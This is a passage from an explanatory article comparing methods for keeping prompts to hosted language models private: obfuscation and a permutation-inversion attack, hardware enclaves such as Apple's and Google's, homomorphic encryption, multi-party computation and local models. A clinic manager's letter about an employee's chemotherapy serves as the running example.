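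PPFT hides the prompt but not the reply. If the provider's model writes a letter about reduced hours during chemotherapy, the provider can read the letter. *From Prompts to Responses* also identifies leakage through the reply as a risk of split inference. Fine-tuning has the same problem, because PPFT disguises the example requests but sends the desired answers as ordinary text. If the dental chain used PPFT to teach a model its house style, the desired answers would be its old letters, and the provider could read about Mr Hughes's debt.

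### Shuffled internal states

Some systems divide the computation among several parties and show one of them the intermediate numbers in a scrambled order. For many of a model's operations, scrambling the inputs changes only the order of the results, so a party that knows the scrambling can put the results back in order afterwards. This is much faster than keeping the numbers encrypted throughout.

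Designers defended these systems by counting the possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024) acknowledges having no proof of security in the strictest sense, but calculates that its attention scores alone could have more than 2^117 orders, far too many to try. *CENTAUR* (2024) tested existing attacks on its scrambled numbers, and the attacks recovered about as little as they did from random input.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on scrambled internal states that does not need their original order. Thomas and colleagues tested candidate tokens one at a time, as Nikolaou and colleagues did, but sorted the numbers in both the candidate's internal state and the scrambled one before comparing them. Similarly, the letters of "orthodontist" can be arranged in about 13 million ways, but anyone with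 a dictionary can sort the scrambled letters alphabetically and look for the word whose sorted letters match.

The researchers tested 1,000 prompts at each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts perfectly against the strongest scrambling they tried, which reordered both the tokens and the numbers within each token's list. Most prompts had at most 50 tokens, but smaller tests on prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes without scrambling.

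The basic attack requires access to the model's parameters and works only on models that read from left to right, as most chat models do. Two of the systems, STIP and CENTAUR, keep the server from seeing the table that converts tokens into embeddings. Thomas and colleagues argue that this does not prevent the attack, because in many models the server can derive the table from the last layer, and in others it could build its own from repeated requests.

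Only a party that receives the scrambled numbers can use the attack to recover the prompt. According to *PermLLM*, its design sends them to the user instead of the model's provider. If so, the provider could not recover the prompt this way, although the number of possible orders would still be a poor argument for security. STIP and CENTAUR send the numbers to companies that should not know the prompt.

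Combining scrambling with a little noise worked better in the first tests. On Gemma, it reduced the reconstruction score from 1.00 to 0.07 without measurably reducing quality. The same noise without scrambling left the score at 0.93. Ten times as much noise reduced the model's performance on a broad set of tasks to 6% of normal. Thomas and colleagues caution that a better attack might still defeat the combination. According to the abstract of the later conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), the attack remains effective against various defences based on scrambling and noise.

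That version proposes Cascade, a system that divides a prompt's tokens among several parties so that none of them sees all the internal states. Thomas and colleagues report that it resists their own attack and earlier ones at a practical speed. But parties that pooled their shares could reconstruct the states and run the original attack, so the user would have to trust them not to cooperate.

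## Enclaves, encrypted computation and local models

The manager in Leeds could also leave the prompt unchanged and use a system that keeps the provider from reading it. The model would work from the full text, including "our only orthodontist" and the chemotherapy, so nobody would have to judge which details to remove. The provider can run the model inside protected hardware or on encrypted data, or the manager can run a model on the clinic's own computer.

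### How an enclave handles a prompt

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software, including the administrator's tools, from accessing it. The user's text is readable inside the enclave, so the model can run as usual.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute for requests that are too demanding for the models on its own devices. A request goes through these steps:

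1. The device asks for machines that are free and receives a small selection. Each machine supplies a signed statement, known as an attestation, with a fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The device compares the fingerprint with a public log of Apple's releases. It sends nothing to a machine whose software is not in the log.
3. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the approved machines can decrypt it. The load balancers that pass it on do not have the keys.
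4. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user.
5. One of the machines decrypts the prompt, computes the reply and deletes the data after sending it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers leave out the remote login and general logging tools that administrators normally use. They change their storage keys at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable. A zero data retention agreement is meant to achieve a similar result, but customers have to trust the provider to honour it. Apple publishes the servers' software within 90 days of recording it in a log, and nobody can remove an entry from that log unnoticed. The security firm Trail of Bits considered the design far better than many others (Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024)).

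With this design, if a judge ordered Apple to preserve prompts, as happened to OpenAI, Apple would have none stored. It would presumably have to release new software that kept them, and no device would use that software until it appeared in the log.

According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company's system also uses an outside relay, keeps the user's identity separate from the prompt and discards the data when the session ends. But the user's device directly checks only the first server. Each server then checks the next, down to the machines that run the model, so the device has to rely on Google's internal checks for the later steps.

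At its launch in November 2025, the system was also harder for outsiders to inspect than Apple's. Google published fingerprints of its server programs, but not the programs themselves. It let an outside auditor, NCC Group (2025), spend 100 person-days reviewing the code. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD enclave platform.

Both companies have since announced changes to these systems. In June 2026, Apple said it would run some requests on Google's cloud, using Nvidia graphics cards and Intel processors. Apple still controls the software, but its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. In September, Google announced that its system, which had erased everything after each task, would gain a lasting memory. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports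 that the memory will be stored encrypted on Google's servers and that only the user's devices will hold the keys. That is safer than an ordinary chat history, although anyone who takes over the user's phone could presumably unlock years of context.

### What can go wrong with an enclave

An attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have flaws. In July 2026, the security firm Sentry described a flaw in Private Cloud Compute for which Apple had paid a $150,000 reward (*Beyond Prompt Injection*, 2026). The man who found it could divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine, according to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026).

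Since 2025, researchers have also shown that someone with physical access to a server can extract keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and use such keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics cards, as SecurityWeek reported. AMD plans no fix, because its enclave technology does not claim to resist physical attacks (AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)). Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope (Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)).

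These replies are reasonable for a customer who mainly worries about a remote intruder, but less reassuring for one who wants protection from the provider, which owns or rents the building where the servers are. A dishonest provider could tamper with its own hardware, though an honest-but-curious one would not. Apple tries to limit the damage by making it hard to steer a chosen person's requests to a particular machine. An attacker who had compromised one server would see some prompts, but could not easily target the manager's.

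A malicious operator may not need physical access. Research suggests that a cloud host could infer sensitive data from patterns in how an enclave uses memory. In its April 2026 response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent this by writing the software inside the enclave more carefully.

Apple's system serves the AI features in Apple's own products, so it does not protect a prompt that the manager types into an ordinary chat website.

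### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, a user hides the number 3 by adding a secret 1,000 to it. The server receives 1,003, multiplies it by 5 and returns 5,015. The user subtracts 5 × 1,000 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5.

The toy scheme fails if the server has to square the number. The square of 1,003 is 1,006,009, and the amount to subtract now depends on the hidden 3. Real schemes can multiply encrypted numbers, but only a limited number of times before the server has to perform a slow refresh called bootstrapping.

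Much of a language model's computation is multiplying numbers by fixed weights and adding the results, which suits encryption fairly well. Addition and multiplication cannot exactly reproduce the non-linear functions between these steps. Softmax, for example, turns scores into shares that add up to one, which requires exponentials and a division. The server has to approximate these with long sequences of multiplications, which require many refreshes.

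Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *ROSETTA* that non-linear functions accounted for more than 70% of the time an earlier encrypted system spent generating text. One softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds. Softmax includes a division that requires inverting a single total, and the common encryption scheme CKKS is wasteful for this because it processes thousands of numbers at once. Yu and colleagues moved the inversion to a different scheme, which looks up the answer in an encrypted table. This cut the softmax time to 22.2 seconds, and text generation as a whole became 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast.

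Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured the whole process of generating text under encryption. The user sends an encrypted prompt and goes offline, and the server chooses every token without learning which one it chose. GPT-2 small, running on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate one token. At that rate, a 150-token letter would take about a day, and GPT-2 small, with only 124 million parameters, could not write a good letter.

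Kanpak and Unat project that the refreshes alone would take 0.44 hours per token for Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Nobody has measured this in a full run.

Other work suggests that these times can fall a good deal. In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported running an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama 3 8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. That is about a fiftieth of the time that Kanpak and Unat's system needed to process a prompt with a far smaller model. The two systems run different programs, and *TurboFHE* timed only the reading of the prompt, so it gives no time per generated token. But it does show that the 544 seconds measured for one design is not a limit.

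The protection is much stronger than that of noisy embeddings. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the server learns the length of the prompt and the number of tokens to generate, but nothing about their content. Unlike PPFT, the method also hides the reply.

### Splitting the text among several companies

Secure multi-party computation divides each number into random-looking shares. To hide Maria's age, the manager's software could send 731 to one company and 321 to another. The shares add up to 1,052, and dropping the thousand leaves 52. Neither company can learn anything about her age from its own share. If each company multiplies its share by 3, they get 2,193 and 963, which add up to 3,156. Dropping the thousands leaves 156, which is 3 × 52.

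Each company can do such calculations alone, but for non-linear functions they have to exchange messages, often many times for a single token. *Beyond Latency* (2026) assumes that a round trip takes 70 milliseconds between distant data centres and 0.02 milliseconds within a local network. Placing the servers side by side would make the system faster, but might make it easier for the companies to pool their shares and read the prompt.

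Some designs do part of the work in advance. The two servers in *FuseFSS* (2026) use cryptographic keys generated before each run, which leaves less to compute during the run but requires creating and storing gigabytes of keys. PUMA, an older system cited in *FESC* (2026), took five minutes to generate one token with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B.

### Running a model locally

If the manager runs the model on the clinic's own computer, no provider receives the prompt, so no provider can train on it, show it to contractors or hand it over from its records. But the computer may keep a copy, as Heppner's devices did.

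Memory is usually the main hardware requirement. A model needs roughly its number of parameters times the size of each, plus room for the conversation. Developers often compress each parameter from 16 bits to four, which lowers quality slightly. At four bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB and fits on many laptops, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 35 GB, which requires a workstation or an expensive laptop.

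A model that fits in memory can still be slow. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters took about four minutes per query on a developer's notebook and 2 to 20 seconds on a powerful Nvidia server. Uncompressed models and large batches of requests need even more hardware. *BayesBench* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on two data-centre graphics cards and a 70-billion-parameter model on eight, though these were choices for one set of experiments, not minimum requirements.

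The best downloadable models are nearly as good as the hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. But these models are too large for an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 GB even at four bits each. A hospital group could buy suitable servers, but a dental chain with 40 staff probably would not.

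The manager would therefore lose much more than three months of progress by using a laptop. The loss depends on the task, and the evidence comes mostly from older models. On the medical and legal questions that Yoon and colleagues used, a version of their system with a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 76% without noise, compared with 93% for the 8-billion version. In Grötzner and Tippe's tests, small models also did poorly at finding contextual clues. A short letter about reduced hours is an easier task, and a current small model could probably draft one that needs only light editing.

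Renting a server is a possible compromise. One research team rented an 80 GB graphics card for $1.35 an hour (*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026)). The chain would control what the software stored, but the text would still be on another company's machine.

### Dividing the work between local and hosted models

The simplest mixed design sends private prompts to a local model and everything else to a hosted one. Nothing leaks from a prompt that stays on the device, but a person or a program has to recognise which prompts are private. The manager might well classify the letter about Maria as routine staff correspondence and send it to the hosted model.

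Other designs split the work on a single request between the user's device and the hosted model. InferDPT uses a local model to correct the hosted model's answer, which worked much better for news articles than for research papers. PPFT uses an encoder small enough to run on an ordinary processor on the user's device. With noise added, PPFT averaged 73% on the medical and legal questions, but attackers could still recover a small part of the prompts.

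That 73% is slightly below the 76% that the 1-billion-parameter version scored without noise. A model of that size could run entirely on a laptop, so on average users would have got slightly better answers by running it locally than by sending noisy prompts to a model eight times as large. The comparison is narrow, because Yoon and colleagues had fine-tuned both models for these kinds of questions, and the larger model still did better on one of the two medical sets. But a mixed design is worth its complexity only if it beats the local model alone, and researchers do not always test this.

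*Privacy-Aware Split Inference* put part of a model on a local graphics card with 24 GB of memory and the rest in the cloud. The smaller of the two models tested has seven billion parameters and takes up about 14 GB uncompressed, so the local card could have held all of it.

*SpliTEE* divides the work between an enclave and an unprotected graphics card in the same data centre. Llama-3B, one of the two small models tested, took on average 14 times as long to run entirely in an enclave on an Intel processor as on the graphics card. Most of the delay came from the processor, because the model took 13 times as long there even without an enclave. In one test with replies of 800 tokens, the split design cut the time from almost 83 seconds to at most 36. The split design also adds noise to the numbers that leave the enclave, and this noise defeated the reconstruction attack at an ε of 1.

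### Can one method do everything?

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue that no single method can protect every prompt well. From 228 papers listed in four surveys, they selected the 31 that dealt with prompt privacy. More than three quarters of these proposed a method for every use of a language model rather than for a particular application, and more than half did not discuss their method's limitations.

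The researchers also examined 11 public tools, all for general chatbot use. Nearly half ran a model locally, and the others relied on sanitisation or enclaves. None used differential privacy, despite its popularity in the research papers. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to how much ease of use matters to people choosing a tool.

They list five properties that a good method should have: protection guarantees, performance (replies as good as those to the original prompt), efficiency, adaptability to different subjects, and accessibility to ordinary users. They examine sanitisation, differential privacy and cryptography, along with attempts to build software on contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by whether it suits its setting. For example, Maria may properly tell her manager her diagnosis, but her manager may not properly pass it on to a contractor who rates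 chatbot replies.

The table rates the main types of defence on the five properties. Ganesh and colleagues do not assess obfuscation, enclaves or local models separately, so the ratings for those three are based on the other evidence.

| Family | Protection | Performance | Efficiency | Adaptability | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | No guarantee | Usually good | High | Limited by what the software recognises | High |
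| DP text rewriting | Formal, but weak at usable settings | Poor | Usually high | Low | Low, since ε is hard to interpret |
| Obfuscation | Rarely proven | Varies | Varies | Varies | Low if the provider must change its service |
| Enclaves | Strong if hardware and software are sound | Unchanged | High on suitable hardware | High | High where available |
| Homomorphic encryption | Mathematical | Close to the original | Very low | High | Low |
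| Local models | Provider receives nothing | Lower on small machines | Depends on hardware | High | Moderate |

Ganesh and colleagues think better engineering will not remove the conflicts between these properties. Text has to keep some information to remain useful, so it will always reveal something. Formal guarantees apply to the numbers that represent a text, and two texts with similar numbers may differ greatly in what they reveal. A tool that adapts to medicine, law and casual email has to rely on its users for decisions that many are not equipped to make.

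Ganesh and colleagues also respond to three opposing views. One is that an imperfect general tool is better than none, because people who face a different tool for every situation may not use any. They accept that a basic tool can help, but warn that it may encourage people to share more than they otherwise would. Some Rescriber users thought hiding one or two details was enough, which gives that warning some support.

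A second view is that general methods are a normal first stage in a young field. Ganesh and colleagues reply that companies already sell them as complete solutions, so users cannot wait for the research to mature. A third view is that software could learn the context by itself. They answer this only briefly, citing work that argues the problem needs social as well as technical changes. This is their weakest reply, since language models already recognise many contextual clues that fixed rules miss.

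The paper's criticism of the field is convincing, but it does not prove its claim that no method could ever have all five properties. The conflict between privacy and usefulness applies when the provider reads the same text as the model. Enclaves and homomorphic encryption let the model process text that the provider cannot read. Encryption also does not depend on measuring how similar two prompts are, because it hides all prompts of the same length equally well. Its main weakness is that it is slow, but it is getting faster. You et al. ran BERT, a small model that analyses text, in 24.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system.

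Enclaves are the best counterexample because they come close to having all five properties. They fall short mainly on guarantees, since the user has to trust the chipmaker, the software and whoever has access to the building. Ganesh and colleagues mention enclaves only when classifying the 11 tools, and do not test their argument against enclaves.

Their practical advice does not depend on the impossibility claim. They recommend testing tools on particular tasks, teaching users about the limits, and separating sensitive uses from ordinary chat, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT Health. The manager's letter would be hard to classify as one or the other because it is a personnel document that contains health information. Even a perfect enclave would not settle whether Maria had agreed to let her manager share her diagnosis with an AI system.
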